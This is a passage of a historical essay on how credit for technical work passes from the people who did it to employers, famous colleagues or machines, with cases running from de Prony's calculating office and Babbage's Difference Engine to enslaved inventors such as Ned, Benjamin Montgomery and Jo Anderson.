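# Automation and the reassignment of credit for technical labour, from the 1780s to AI in 2026

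## What credit is and how to tell who earned it

Credit for technical work is public recognition that a particular person or thing produced a result, such as an inventor's name on a patent, an author's name on a paper, a prize, or a mention in a newspaper or textbook. Credit is reassigned when it passes from the people who did the work to a supervisor, a better-known colleague, an employer or a machine. Historians have traced this in the calculating offices of the 1790s, the workshops of American slaveholders, the Harvard Observatory, twentieth-century machine shops and the rooms that housed the first electronic computers. The question of who earned the credit now also arises with AI systems, which some people credit with discoveries and proofs. In some of these cases the machine did far less than was advertised, and in others it did a great deal, so each case has to be examined separately.

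### Credit, ownership, pay and blame

People often confuse four questions: who gets the recognition, who owns the result, who gets the money and who is responsible if it fails. An ordinary employment dispute shows that these questions can have different answers.

A Unilever research company in Britain employed Ian Shanks from 1982 to 1986 to develop biosensors, devices that use a biological reaction to detect a chemical. According to NIPC Law's *Employees' Inventions* (2019), he earned £18,000 a year and had a company car. The rest of this account comes from the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Shanks (Appellant) v Unilever Plc and others (Respondents)* (2019). Shanks conceived an invention, but under British patent law the rights belonged to his employer from the outset. The employer transferred them to its parent company for £100. Unilever obtained patents, which brought it a net benefit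 of about £24.3 million over the years.

In 2006 Shanks applied for compensation, which the law allows where a patent has been of "outstanding" benefit to the employer. A patent office hearing officer turned him down in 2013, and the High Court and the Court of Appeal also awarded him nothing. The Supreme Court awarded him £2 million. It accepted 5 per cent of £24.3 million, about £1.2 million, as a fair share, and held that the award should also make up for inflation while he waited.

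Unilever owned the invention throughout, and Shanks's pay was a salary and then, thirteen years after he asked, a £2 million share. He always had the credit, since the Court treated him as the inventor and called the patents "the Shanks patents". The Court held that "outstanding" refers to the employer's benefit, not the employee's inventiveness, so the £2 million did not measure how clever he had been, and a brilliant idea that made Unilever no money would have earned him nothing extra.

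Blame can fall on someone other than those who received the credit. If a product based on the patents had given false readings, customers would have blamed the company that sold it. In science, authorship is meant to keep credit and blame together. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* ties authorship to responsibility and accountability for the published work as well as to credit.

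### How patents, papers and publicity give credit

Patents have the strictest rules. Under Britain's *Patents Act 1977*, the inventor is "the actual deviser of the invention" and has a right to be named in the patent, whoever owns it. According to the chapter *Section 13* of the UK patent office's manual, the front page normally lists applicants and inventors separately, even when they are the same people. An applicant who is not the inventor, such as an employer, must file a form that names the inventor and explains how the applicant gained the right to the patent. The office takes the form at face value. Anyone who thinks a name is missing can apply to have it added at any time. If the claim succeeds, the office publishes the change and updates its register but leaves the original form unaltered, so a historian may find two versions on file.

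Legal inventorship is much narrower than having done the work. In the United States, according to the University of Tennessee Research Foundation's *Who Is an Inventor?*, the test is whether a person contributed to the conception of the invention. Helping to build it and make it work, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not count by itself. A person's rank does not matter, though. In *Ethicon v. United States Surgical* (1998), an appeals court agreed that an electronics technician was joint inventor of a surgical instrument with a medical doctor because, according to the law firm Finnegan, the technician had conceived several of its features. The US patent office's manual cites the same case and adds that contributing to a single claim (one of the numbered statements of what a patent covers) is enough.

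Scientific papers give credit through the list of authors and through citations. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that scientists come to own a finding by giving it away. Once they publish it, others may use it but owe them a citation. Recognition by peers is the basic outside reward in this system, and income, promotion and access to equipment derive from it. Some papers now carry a company's name in the byline, and a person whose name never appears there has no such recognition to exchange for the other rewards.

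Publicity has no formal process for claiming credit or appealing when it is misassigned. The historian Margaret Rossiter observed in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993) that readers recognise familiar names, so reporters and editors take shortcuts and routinely distort who did what.

How credit is assigned directly affects careers. One Nobel laureate in medicine said that when a young scientist who has published only with a famous colleague applies for a job, people ask how much of the work was really the applicant's. It affects the writing of history later, through reference books. Rossiter counted 25 women among the roughly 2,000 entries in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* of 1970 to 1980, which many later writers use as a starting point.

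### The invisible technician, the Matthew effect and the Matilda effect

Historians and sociologists have described several regular ways in which credit goes astray, and three of their terms recur in what follows.

*The Invisible Technician* (1989), by the historian of science Steven Shapin, uses Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century laboratory as its example. Boyle employed assistants who built apparatus, ran the trials and recorded the results. One was Denis Papin, later known for his work on steam, but Boyle did not name most of the others in his books. Shapin attributes this to social standing. Boyle's contemporaries trusted a gentleman's word and regarded a servant's labour as something the master had done, so the assistant's skill did not count as knowledge. The handbook chapter *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016) repeats Shapin's slightly mischievous remark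 that when masters did mention technicians, it was usually to account for a mistake or an accident. Shapin's argument concerns who had the authority to speak for an experiment. He does not accuse Boyle of stealing theories from his staff, and he leaves open how much any one assistant contributed.

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) examines how fame affects who gets credit. It draws on long interviews in which the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman asked American Nobel laureates about their work. The laureates repeatedly said that they got too much credit. On joint papers, one physicist said, "the man who's best known gets more credit, an inordinate amount of credit". Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He found it mainly in joint work by people of unequal reputation,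 and in cases where a famous scientist and an unknown one made the same discovery independently.

Those two settings matter because the effect is unequal credit for contributions that are equal or that nobody can separate. A famous scientist who gets more credit for doing more is not an example. Merton trusted the laureates because they were testifying against their own interest. Their testimony is strong evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how often it occurs. In 1988 Merton added a neater case. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby had conceived and written two papers together, published them back to back, and alternated the order of their names. By 1985 other authors had cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's first about 310 times. Lewontin was the better known of the two among the papers' readers. The comparison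 is only suggestive, because one paper described a method and the other its results.

Merton also thought the effect was useful in one way, because a well-known name gets a good idea read sooner. Rossiter objected that he described the misallocation as functional when he should have deplored it. That is a little unfair, since Merton wrote in the 1968 paper that the effect penalises scientists early in their careers, and that it violates science's own norms when a name becomes a substitute for judgement. He described how a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh reached a committee of the British Association with the author's name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

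Rossiter took up the neglected half of the verse, about those who lose the little they have. She named the Matilda effect after Matilda Joslyn Gage (1826–98), an American suffragist who noticed that the more women worked, the more the men around them profited and the less credit the women got. Gage herself was largely forgotten by later generations. One of Rossiter's examples is Nettie Stevens, who discovered in 1905 that chromosomes determine sex. Edwin Wilson of Columbia University also discovered this, and the textbooks credited him. Another is Lise Meitner, who worked for decades with the chemist Otto Hahn and recognised in 1939 that their results meant nuclear fission, but the Nobel Prize went to Hahn alone.

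Gabrielle Birchak notes in *The Math of Matilda* (2026) that people often retell the Matilda effect as a story of a man stealing a woman's discovery. Rossiter's cases are more varied. When the physicist Hertha Ayrton's husband fell ill and wanted to seem able to finish his work, she carried it out and chose to publish it under his name. The pathologist George Whipple won a Nobel Prize in 1934 for work he had done with Frieda Robscheit-Robbins, his associate for thirty years. He praised her lavishly and gave her part of the money, but she was not named on the prize. Rossiter also allowed for exceptions, most notably Marie Curie. Her large collection of cases does not show how often women lose credit, which other researchers have since tried to measure.

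### Five questions to ask of a case

Nearly all the disputes over credit in the history of technology become clearer under the same five questions:

1. Who did which part of the work?
2. What records of it survive?
3. Whose names appeared in public?
4. At which step did the other names drop out?
5. Did anyone correct the record?

The paper that introduced the Matthew effect is a good test case. Zuckerman conducted the interviews and based her 1965 doctoral dissertation on them, while Merton developed the concept and wrote the article. The dissertation survives, and the article cites it in many footnotes, but Merton was the only named author. The original byline has not changed, though Merton corrected the record in a note to a 1973 reprint and again in 1988, when he quoted his earlier admission that "clearly, the paper should have appeared under joint authorship". Rossiter went further and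 wrote that Zuckerman had done most of the work on which the effect rested, and even a corrected byline could not show whether she or Merton was right.

The fourth question is the one people most often skip. In the early 1960s the sociologists Anselm Strauss and Lee Rainwater sent a questionnaire to nearly 10,000 American chemists and made sure that 7.5 per cent of them were women, but they left the women's answers out of the book. Someone who read only the book might suppose that the survey had never reached any women.

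### Two hazards for the historian

Employers made most of the surviving records of technical work, for their own purposes. A payroll shows wages and hours, and a patent form names the people the applicant believes to be the inventors. Neither has a space to record that an assistant noticed why the apparatus kept failing. According to the 2016 handbook chapter, technicians were not so much written out of the history of science as "never written into" it, and rereading an employer's records cannot recover a name that the employer never entered.

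The organisation of work can make it harder to tell who earned credit. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, summarise Harry Braverman's 1970s argument that managers take over the planning and leave workers only the execution. If Braverman was right, the plans are in the office files, while much of what workers figured out at the bench was never written down. Similarly, Ali, Dick and colleagues, in *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), use "hidden labour" for the unacknowledged human work that makes AI systems practical, such as labelling data and moderating content. They argue that automation tends to redistribute work more than it replaces it.

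Not every gap in an archive conceals a neglected genius. Qin and Cheon note that critics of Braverman complained that he romanticised craft work. A historian who suspects a hidden contribution still needs evidence from outside the employer's files, such as letters, court testimony, notebooks or interviews, and sometimes there is none.

Stories that correct the record can replace one lone hero with another. The engineer John Lienhard, in a University of Houston radio essay that cites Shapin, celebrates Boyle's assistant Papin as the man who "set the steam engine in motion to drive our modern world". That leaves out Thomas Newcomen, who built the first practical piston engine, and everyone who worked for him. Rossiter's account of fission similarly omits Otto Frisch, who worked out the physics with his aunt, Meitner. It mentions the chemist Fritz Strassmann, who did the decisive experiments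 with Hahn, only in a quotation from Hahn.

Gage did the same in 1870, when she disputed Eli Whitney's claim to have invented the cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. She held that Catharine Greene had told him how to put the pieces together. (Rossiter repeats this but misnames Greene "Constance".) Even if Gage was right about Greene, her version only splits the credit between two people, and it contains no more than Whitney's about the enslaved people who worked with cotton every day.

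## Calculating tables by division of labour: de Prony, Babbage and Clement, 1790s to 1840s

A table of logarithms let an astronomer, surveyor or navigator do a long multiplication as an addition. France needed new tables in the 1790s because the revolutionary government was replacing the old measures with decimal ones. The right angle was now divided into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so the printed tables of sines and tangents did not match the new units. The job went to Gaspard de Prony (1755–1839), an engineer who ran the Bureau du Cadastre, the office meant to survey France's land so that the state could tax it fairly.

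De Prony split the calculation among three groups of people, and Charles Babbage in London later designed a machine to replace the largest group. Both men became famous for this work, but hardly anyone remembers the people who did de Prony's adding or the men who cut Babbage's metal.

In an 1824 speech to the Academy of Sciences, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony said that he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a second-hand bookshop at the passage on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the way factories manufacture pins. Roegel (2011) doubts parts of this account in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*. De Prony did not mention Smith in his notice of 1801, and he said that he had been prepared for the idea by teaching at the École Polytechnique, which did not yet exist at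 that date. The comparison with pins is also loose, because Smith's pin-makers each did a different operation, whereas nearly everyone in de Prony's largest group did the same one.

### Three tiers and the method of differences

According to the 1824 speech, the top tier was four or five mathematicians, who chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental numbers. Below them, seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into figures and filled in the top line of each sheet. The third tier, of seventy or eighty people, filled in the other 99 lines. They needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. De Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of the numbers came from formulas and the rest from these additions and subtractions.

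The technique that allowed it is the method of differences. Babbage liked to demonstrate it with the formula x² + x + 41:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

A first difference is the gap between one value and the next, and a second difference is the gap between two neighbouring first differences. Here the first difference is 2x + 2, which rises by 2 at each step, so the second difference is always 2.

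A person can extend the table by addition alone. Adding 2 to 8 gives 10, and adding 10 to 61 gives 71. Adding 2 to 10 then gives 12, and adding 12 to 71 gives 83. The formula gives the same values (25 + 5 + 41 = 71 and 36 + 6 + 41 = 83), but someone who had never seen it could continue the table indefinitely from the three starting numbers 41, 2 and 2.

Logarithms are harder, because their differences never become exactly constant. Over a short range, though, the higher differences are so small that a calculator can treat the last one as constant. For the numbers from 10,000 to 200,000, the skilled calculators worked out the logarithm and up to six differences at every 200th number, and the third tier filled in the logarithms between by addition. The first difference at a number n is M(1/n − 1/2n² + 1/3n³ − …), where M is about 0.4343. Adding it to the logarithm of n gives the logarithm of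 n + 1.

By Roegel's formula, an error in the first difference grows 200-fold by the end of the stretch, an error in the second 19,900-fold, and an error in the third more than 1.3 million-fold. So the mathematicians prescribed 14 decimal places for the logarithm, 16 for the first difference, 18 for the second and so on, to end up with 12 they could trust. Choosing the number of places took mathematical knowledge, and the third tier had no part in it.

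In 1824 de Prony even said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with the most limited intelligence. But in December 1795, when the army wanted to take some of his staff, he had protested in a letter that men with the same talent were extremely hard to find and that newcomers needed several months of training (quoted in Peaucelle 2012, *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*). He had a motive to exaggerate both times, since in 1795 he wanted to keep his workers and in 1824 he was advertising his method.

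The manuscripts give some support to the 1795 version, because they show that somebody was using judgement. In many places a calculator carried an extra digit beyond what the standard procedure required and got a more accurate answer. Roegel thinks that people in the two lower tiers may have done this on their own initiative. The mathematician Lefort, who examined the volumes in 1858, found that near the end of some stretches the calculators had arbitrarily adjusted the differences to stop errors from piling up.

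### How many people, and were they hairdressers?

De Prony's figures for the number of people in the third tier grew over time, from 60 or 80 in 1801 to 70 or 80 in 1824 and 150 to 200 in 1832. Roegel went through the salary lists and thinks there were never more than 20 or 25. The astronomer Lalande, who described the project in 1795 while it was under way, said 15.

Roegel also checked the figure by arithmetic. The tables hold about 400,000 values, and the office calculated each one twice. At 100 correct results per person per day, the work would take 8,000 person-days, or 500 days for 16 people. Peaucelle used the payrolls to count eight mathematicians and about fifteen calculators for the first complete set. He also found de Prony's own list of everyone who took part at any stage, which has 58 names. A similarly loose count might explain the figure given in 1801, but the figure of 150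 to 200 remains unexplained.

These workers are best known as hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of business by changing the fashion. History of Information titles its account *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers*. Roegel traces the story to a lecture that Charles Dupin, a friend of de Prony, gave in November 1824. Dupin said only that some of the third tier had been hairdressers.

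Dupin was in a good position to know, because he belonged to the Academy that had heard de Prony, five months earlier, describe the third tier as people from very different worlds, many of whom had found a refuge from the politics of the time in his workshop. But Dupin was speaking about thirty years after the event, nobody seems to have told the story before him, and de Prony himself seems never to have mentioned hairdressers. Walckenaer doubted the story in 1940. Roegel dismisses that doubt because Walckenaer trusted Dupin on other matters, but suggests that there were perhaps only two or three hairdressers and that a 1990 article by the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness made far too much of them.

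The salary lists give names and pay, and for some people a section, so they cannot rule out one former hairdresser, but they do rule out a room full of them. Sixteen of the people who computed the second set of tables were geographers who had come to Paris through a national competition to survey the city. De Prony said he set them to adding because he had no field instruments to give them.

### Whose names survived

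When de Prony described the top tier in print in 1801, he named only Adrien-Marie Legendre, already a famous mathematician. In his lectures at the École Polytechnique, however, he credited two lesser-known men, José María de Lanz and Charles Haros, for work on the interpolation formulas. The title of the shorter set of tables states that the Bureau calculated them under the direction of de Prony, whose name is on the Eiffel Tower.

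A few of the calculators signed their sheets at the end of a stretch of additions. One, called Ferat, wrote that he had finished on 27 Ventôse of year 4, which is 17 March 1796. Roegel lists fifteen such names in the tables of logarithms of numbers and thinks that, with more signed sheets, it might be possible to work out who computed every page. The full tables were never printed, so only people who consulted the manuscripts could have seen the signatures.

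Some of the staff complained at the time. Jean-Guillaume Garnier, who ran the calculating section until 1797, wrote in his autobiography that he had handed his work to de Prony, who took "the lion's share" of it. The mathematician Théveneau is supposed to have told his chief to his face that he deserved the post more, though this comes from a biographical dictionary and may be exaggerated. Louis Saget, one of the calculators who signed sheets, wanted money rather than recognition. He wrote that he was computing 200 logarithms a day for 2,600 francs a year while others got 3,400, and de Prony raised his pay to 3,000.

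De Prony also avoided blame for the failure to print the tables. In a speech of 1824 he attributed it to the printer's contract and the collapse of the paper currency. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (Peaucelle, 2012) argues that the currency crisis was a convenient excuse for a problem with errors. The first set took nine months and had so many mistakes that de Prony ordered the whole calculation again. The recalculation and checking took about twice as many people two and a half years. Peaucelle puts the overall output at about 20 values per person per day. The Dutch table-maker Adriaan Vlacq had managed between 32 and 65 in the seventeenth century.

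This comparison is rough, because Vlacq worked to 10 decimal places and the Bureau to 14. Still, it's not clear that de Prony's office was any faster, even though it became the standard example of how much divided labour speeds up calculation.

### Babbage puts the third tier into brass

The English mathematician Babbage (1791–1871) learned of the French tables around 1820, when the British and French governments were discussing a joint edition. In 1822 he built a small working model of a machine that calculated by differences. Green explains that he named it the Difference Engine after the method, and that it won him the gold medal of the Astronomical Society.

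The same year, Babbage wrote an open letter to Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, in which he described de Prony's three tiers and proposed that the engine do the third tier's work. *Human computers, the labourious history of computing* (RYBN, 2025) quotes the letter, in which Babbage promised more accurate tables "at a much cheaper rate". He estimated that the number of calculators would fall from ninety-six to twelve, based on de Prony's count of his workers. If the third tier had really been about twenty people, the engine would have replaced about twenty.

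The proposal was mechanically sound. The third tier only added and subtracted, which a column of toothed wheels can do. Babbage also removed the need for subtraction. On a machine with ten digits, adding 9,999,999,983 has the same effect as subtracting 17, because the 1 carried past the tenth digit is lost.

In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage retold de Prony's story in a chapter on the division of mental labour. He compared de Prony to a man planning a cotton mill, and argued that dividing the work saves as much time in thinking as in making things. The book also explains what economists call the Babbage principle. If one person does a whole job, the employer has to pay for the highest skill that any part of it requires, but if the job is divided, he can pay for only the skill each part needs. Dividing the calculation of tables therefore avoids paying a mathematician's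 wage for addition.

The pay lists for the winter of 1795–96 show a calculator on 3,750 francs a year, half a section chief's salary and nearly a third of de Prony's 12,000. Babbage, however, later described the third tier's labour as almost mechanical and said that an employer could always buy it cheaply.

Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini (2024), in *AI at Work*, take Babbage as the clearest source for a general theory of automation, in which managers first divide the work and engineers then copy the division into a machine. The Difference Engine fits this theory well, and it also shows that Babbage, oddly, gave machines more credit than people for the same work. He called the additions nearly mechanical when a person in Paris did them, but offered the result as proof that machinery could take over mental labour when brass wheels did them. In his memoirs of 1864 he wrote of teaching his later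 and more ambitious design, the Analytical Engine, to "foresee", which referred to a mechanism that worked out all the carries in an addition at once.

Some of the grander claims came from people other than Babbage. The writer Dionysius Lardner publicised the engine in the *Edinburgh Review* in July 1834, and *Automatic Computation*, an essay on Babbage's method, warns against attributing Lardner's views to Babbage. It recommends the five papers Babbage wrote in 1822, before he had serious plans for a full-sized machine.

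### Joseph Clement and the tools

Babbage could design the engine but not make it, so in 1823 he used a government grant to hire Joseph Clement (1779–1844), one of the best draughtsmen and toolmakers in London. Clement was a weaver's son. According to the short biography *Joseph Clement*, the spread of machinery in weaving pushed him into other work, and he thatched and slated roofs until he was 23. In his spare time he befriended the village blacksmith, and together they built a lathe.

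Babbage worked out what each part of the engine had to do. Clement and his draughtsmen turned this into working drawings, and his workshop made the parts. The engine needed thousands of wheels and axles, far more alike than workshops of the time usually produced, so Clement also designed lathes and other tools to cut them. Joseph Whitworth, who later gave Britain its standard screw thread, worked in Clement's shop.

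In December 1827 Clement asked for £150 and, when pressed, put the request in writing. He certified that eight men, whom he did not name, had been at work on the machine for five weeks and that he had taken on another to help him with the drawing. The recipient was probably the astronomer John Herschel, who looked after the project while Babbage was abroad. He put the delay down to Clement's "singular slowness of thought" and called the note "a curiosity at least as great as the Engine will be when done". He thought Clement slow because Clement wrote awkwardly, although Clement was making the most precise machinery in London.

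The government was paying for the work and owned the engine and its drawings. By the custom of the trade, however, the tools belonged to the craftsman who had made them, even when his customer had paid for them. Babbage resented this, and he and Clement had already fallen out over bills in 1829, when the work stopped for months.

The final quarrel was over moving the work next to Babbage's house, where the government put up a fireproof workshop. Clement, who had other customers and a shop across the river, asked for compensation, and the Treasury would not agree to his terms. Babbage had often paid Clement himself and claimed the money back later, but now he refused to advance any more. In 1833 Clement stopped work and dismissed his men. He kept the tools, and the drawings and finished parts went to the new building the next year.

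By then the state had spent about £17,000. Clement's men had made roughly half of the 25,000 parts and, in 1832, had assembled some 2,000 of them into a section of the calculator. Nobody took the project up again. To finish it, Babbage would have had to buy or remake the tools and find men who could use them, and in 1834 he became absorbed in the Analytical Engine. The government formally gave up in 1842. The section that Clement's men assembled worked, which counts against the older explanation that the project failed because the metalworking of the day was not good enough.

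### Who did the thinking?

In *Babbage's Intelligence* (1994), the historian of science Simon Schaffer drew a general argument from this quarrel. The engine depended on skilled workers at every stage, and Babbage and Clement fought over who owned the products of the workers' skill. Meanwhile, in his book on factories, Babbage attributed intelligence to the people who plan and oversee the work. Schaffer concluded that a machine looks intelligent only when the audience cannot see the labour around it, and that calling the engine intelligent helped to hide the workers. His *OK Computer* (2007) extended the question to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and reported the complaint that the test leaves out most of what people rely on when they judge someone intelligent.

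Schaffer's case is much stronger for the making of the engine than for its running. Clement's eight men were invisible to anyone who admired the finished section. But once somebody turned the handle, the engine itself did the additions that de Prony's third tier had done by hand. The workshop shows that the skill had moved from a large number of people who could add to a smaller number who could cut metal to an exact size.

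Lorraine Daston, another historian of science, argued in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) that eighteenth-century philosophers had treated calculating as a model of intelligence, and that it lost status as projects like de Prony's handed it to people with little schooling. RYBN, an art collective, reports her view that the work in the Paris office had become so repetitive that people were in effect doing it mechanically. In later work she has treated calculation as real labour, which tires people and demands constant attention, with or without machines to help. Observatories and government offices went on hiring human computers for more than a century after Babbage's first model.

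The two arguments are not entirely consistent. If calculation had already lost its standing as intelligence, a machine that could calculate should not have impressed anyone as intelligent. Perhaps the low status attached to the people who calculated more than to calculation itself. Daston's account also has to allow for the calculators who carried an extra digit without being told to.

There is still a good case for giving Babbage the main credit. He conceived the mechanism, and conception is the legal test of inventorship. He also went on designing without Clement, and in the late 1840s he drew up a simpler Difference Engine. The Science Museum in London completed its calculating section from his drawings in 1991, and it worked. The museum's engineers, Reg Crick and Barrie Holloway, had to correct some mistakes in the drawings, but Babbage's underlying idea was right.

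By the same test, Clement deserves credit for the tools, which he conceived, and possibly for some details of the engine, since he and his assistants drew the parts as well as cutting them. He was recognised within his trade, receiving a gold medal from the Society of Arts for a lathe in 1827, but had very little recognition outside it. Babbage kept the finished section of the engine in his house and showed it to guests at his Saturday parties, where they could turn the handle, watch the parts from Clement's workshop move, and listen to Babbage explain them.

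## Enslaved inventors and metalworkers, 1780s to 1860s

When Joseph Clement fell out with Babbage, he kept his tools, dismissed his men and went on serving his other customers. An enslaved craftsman could do none of this, because someone else owned his time and sold what he made. That person usually also wrote the letters and accounts that historians now depend on.

Historians are much surer about some enslaved inventors than about others. Ned, a blacksmith in Mississippi, invented a cotton scraper, and his owner said so in writing to the federal government. Jo Anderson of Virginia probably helped to build the McCormick reaper, but nobody knows whether any of the ideas in it were his. In 2023 a historian claimed that Black ironworkers in Jamaica had invented the rolling process that made Henry Cort famous, but the evidence is weak.

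### Ned's cotton scraper and the inventor's oath

In 1857 Oscar J. E. Stuart, a planter and lawyer in Pike County, Mississippi, wanted a patent on a machine devised by Ned, a blacksmith he had inherited from his late wife's estate. The law firm Harness IP (2020) says the machine ploughed and scraped both sides of a row of cotton at once. According to HistoryNet, it let one worker with two horses do the work of four workers with four mules.

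Under the Patent Act of 1836, only the "original and first inventor" could receive a patent, and applicants had to swear what country they were citizens of (Swanson, 2020, *Race and Selective Legal Memory*). Stuart was a citizen, but he could not truthfully swear that he had invented the scraper. Ned had invented it, but he could not have sworn that he was an American citizen, because the Supreme Court had just held in the Dred Scott case that no Black American, enslaved or free, was one. Frye (2017) points out a more basic obstacle in *Invention of a Slave*, which is that a slave could not take an oath at all.

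Nobody could apply for a patent on an enslaved person's invention. The American patent act had no equivalent of the form on which British employers now name the employee who made an invention.

Stuart could have sworn falsely that the scraper was his own idea, and the patent office would probably never have found out. Ned is very likely known only because Stuart told the truth. Other owners may have claimed such inventions as their own, and those patents would look like any others.

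Accounts differ on how Stuart sought the patent. According to HistoryNet and Harness IP, he first applied in Ned's name. In John Lienhard's University of Houston radio essay, *Slave Inventors*, he writes directly to the Secretary of the Interior, Jacob Thompson, and loses his temper at the suggestion that Ned might hold a patent. The official letters are clearer. Swanson cites a letter of 24 November 1857 from the patent commissioner, Joseph Holt, to Stuart, and another of 12 December in which Holt explained his reasoning to Thompson. Thompson then consulted the Attorney General, Jeremiah Black.

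Black answered on 10 June 1858 in three sentences, a copy of which is in the National Archives as *Letter from the Attorney General to Secretary of the Interior*. He agreed with Holt, for Holt's reasons, that a machine invented by a slave could not "in the present state of the law, be patented", even if it was new and useful. He added that a patent issued to the master would not protect the master in court, presumably meaning that anyone the master sued could reply that the master was not the inventor.

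The ruling also hurt people unconnected to Stuart. Free Black Americans had been getting patents for decades, including Thomas Jennings, who received one in 1821 for a method of dry-cleaning clothes. By Holt's reasoning, free Black Americans weren't citizens either, and Frye found that the Patent Office refused at least one of them. Swanson points out that a citizen of an African country could still apply, because he could swear to his citizenship.

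Stuart was furious on his own behalf. He wrote to the Mississippi politician John Quitman that a master owned the products of his slave's intellect just as he owned the products of the slave's hands. He argued that denying him the patent protected his property less well than other citizens'. In a postscript he suggested changing the law. According to Frye, slaveholders tried to get the Patent Act amended and failed.

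Stuart then went ahead without a patent. In 1860 he opened a factory in Summit, Mississippi, and sold the machine as "the Stuart Double Plow and Double Scraper, an invention of a negro slave". One farmer wrote to congratulate him on refuting the abolitionists' claim that slavery stunted the mind, and asked when a free Negro had ever invented anything. Jennings had, and so had Norbert Rillieux of New Orleans, who invented a way of refining sugar in 1846. Lienhard attributes the remark about abolitionists to Stuart's advertising, while HistoryNet attributes it to the farmer's letter. Both would be right if Stuart printed the letter as a testimonial.

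This case is unusual because the owner had a reason to give the credit away. Slaveholders generally defended slavery by claiming that Black people were intellectually inferior, and enslaved people who invented useful machines were awkward for that argument. According to a later version of Frye's article, slaveholders responded that slavery itself had improved the inventor, which made every enslaved inventor an argument for slavery. Stuart's slogan credited "a negro slave" without naming Ned, and put Stuart's own name on the machine. Ned's name survives in the correspondence about the patent, but historians know nothing about how he learned his trade.

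### Benjamin Montgomery and the Confederate patent law

Benjamin Montgomery's career is much better documented. A child in his first owner's family taught him to read and write. The family sold him in 1836, when he was 17, and Joseph Davis bought him for a plantation near Vicksburg, Mississippi. Montgomery ran away, and after his capture Davis let him use his library. He learned to survey land, repair levees, draw architectural plans and run the steam-powered cotton gin.

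Montgomery also designed a boat propeller with light, angled blades to replace the paddle wheels of river steamers. Joseph's younger brother Jefferson Davis, then a senator, applied for a patent on Joseph's behalf. The Patent Office rejected that application and a second one he made in Montgomery's name. HistoryNet dates this to 1857, while Lienhard puts it a year or so after the Attorney General's ruling.

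Jefferson Davis became president of the Confederacy in 1861, and its new patent law dealt with the problem by changing the oath. A master could swear that his slave was the original inventor and receive the patent with all its rights. On paper this was more honest than a false oath by the master, because it recorded who had the idea. Inventorship and ownership were split in the same way between Ian Shanks and Unilever, but Shanks drew a salary, could resign, and could take his employer to court. According to HistoryNet, the Confederate office granted some 200 patents, and the details disappeared when officials dismantled it before the fall of Richmond. That makes it hard to say whether any master used the provision.

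Around the time Union troops captured Vicksburg in 1863, Montgomery went to Cincinnati and applied for a patent himself. His draughtsman later remembered seeing Vicksburg newspapers that praised the propeller, and that an expert model-maker had said nobody in his own shop could match the finish of Montgomery's model. Colour was no longer a legal bar, because in 1862 a new Attorney General, Edward Bates, had declared that all Americans born in the country were citizens. Montgomery still did not get the patent, and nobody knows why, though the draughtsman wondered whether the final fee had gone unpaid. In 1867 Joseph Davis sold Montgomery the plantation.

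Montgomery had some public credit during the war but no legal right. In the 1840s Benjamin Bradley, who was enslaved in Maryland, invented a steam engine, sold it, and bought his freedom with the money.

Bates's opinion and the constitutional amendments after the Civil War made the 1858 ruling obsolete. Lawyers forgot it, but Swanson shows that African American writers remembered. In 1913 Henry E. Baker, a Black lawyer who worked at the patent office, retold the story in *The Colored Inventor*, along with one of the first lists of Black patent holders. The publishing arm of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, then a new and poor organisation, printed it. Baker and later writers cared about patents because each one was a government certificate that its holder had invented something, which racists denied Black people could do. Swanson admits that she consulted Baker's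 list for a long time before she paid much attention to what he wrote about the 1858 opinion.

### Jo Anderson and the McCormick reaper

The mechanical reaper cut grain with a horse-drawn blade, so farmers could plant more than they could harvest by hand. In the traditional story, Robert McCormick of Walnut Grove, Virginia, gave up trying to build a reaper in 1831 after years of work. His son Cyrus, aged 22, then built a better one on a different principle within six weeks and demonstrated it in a neighbour's oats.

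Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, notes that no account from the time describes the 1831 harvest. Nearly all the evidence comes from later recollections by people with a stake in a patent suit or a family quarrel. After comparing the accounts from both sides of the family, he thinks that Cyrus McCormick, his father Robert, a local blacksmith named John McCown, and Jo Anderson, whom the family enslaved, probably all contributed to the 1831 machine.

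Anderson's own account survives in an 1885 interview, *Old Joe Anderson, Greenville, Once slave of C. H. McC*. He was 78, could not walk, and was living in a cabin that Cyrus had given him. The interviewer, Hanna, was a sales manager in the McCormick company's Chicago office and a friend of Cyrus, who had died the year before. *Encyclopedia Virginia*, which published the transcript, cautions that this must have shaped what Anderson felt he could safely say. When Hanna asked whether he wasn't glad that slavery had ended, for instance, Anderson replied that it might be good in some ways.

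Anderson insisted that Cyrus had invented the reaper, though some people nearby credited Robert. He said that Robert's machine was ingenious but did not work, and that there would never have been a reaper without Cyrus, who drew his plans on big sheets of paper and made several small models before one satisfied him.

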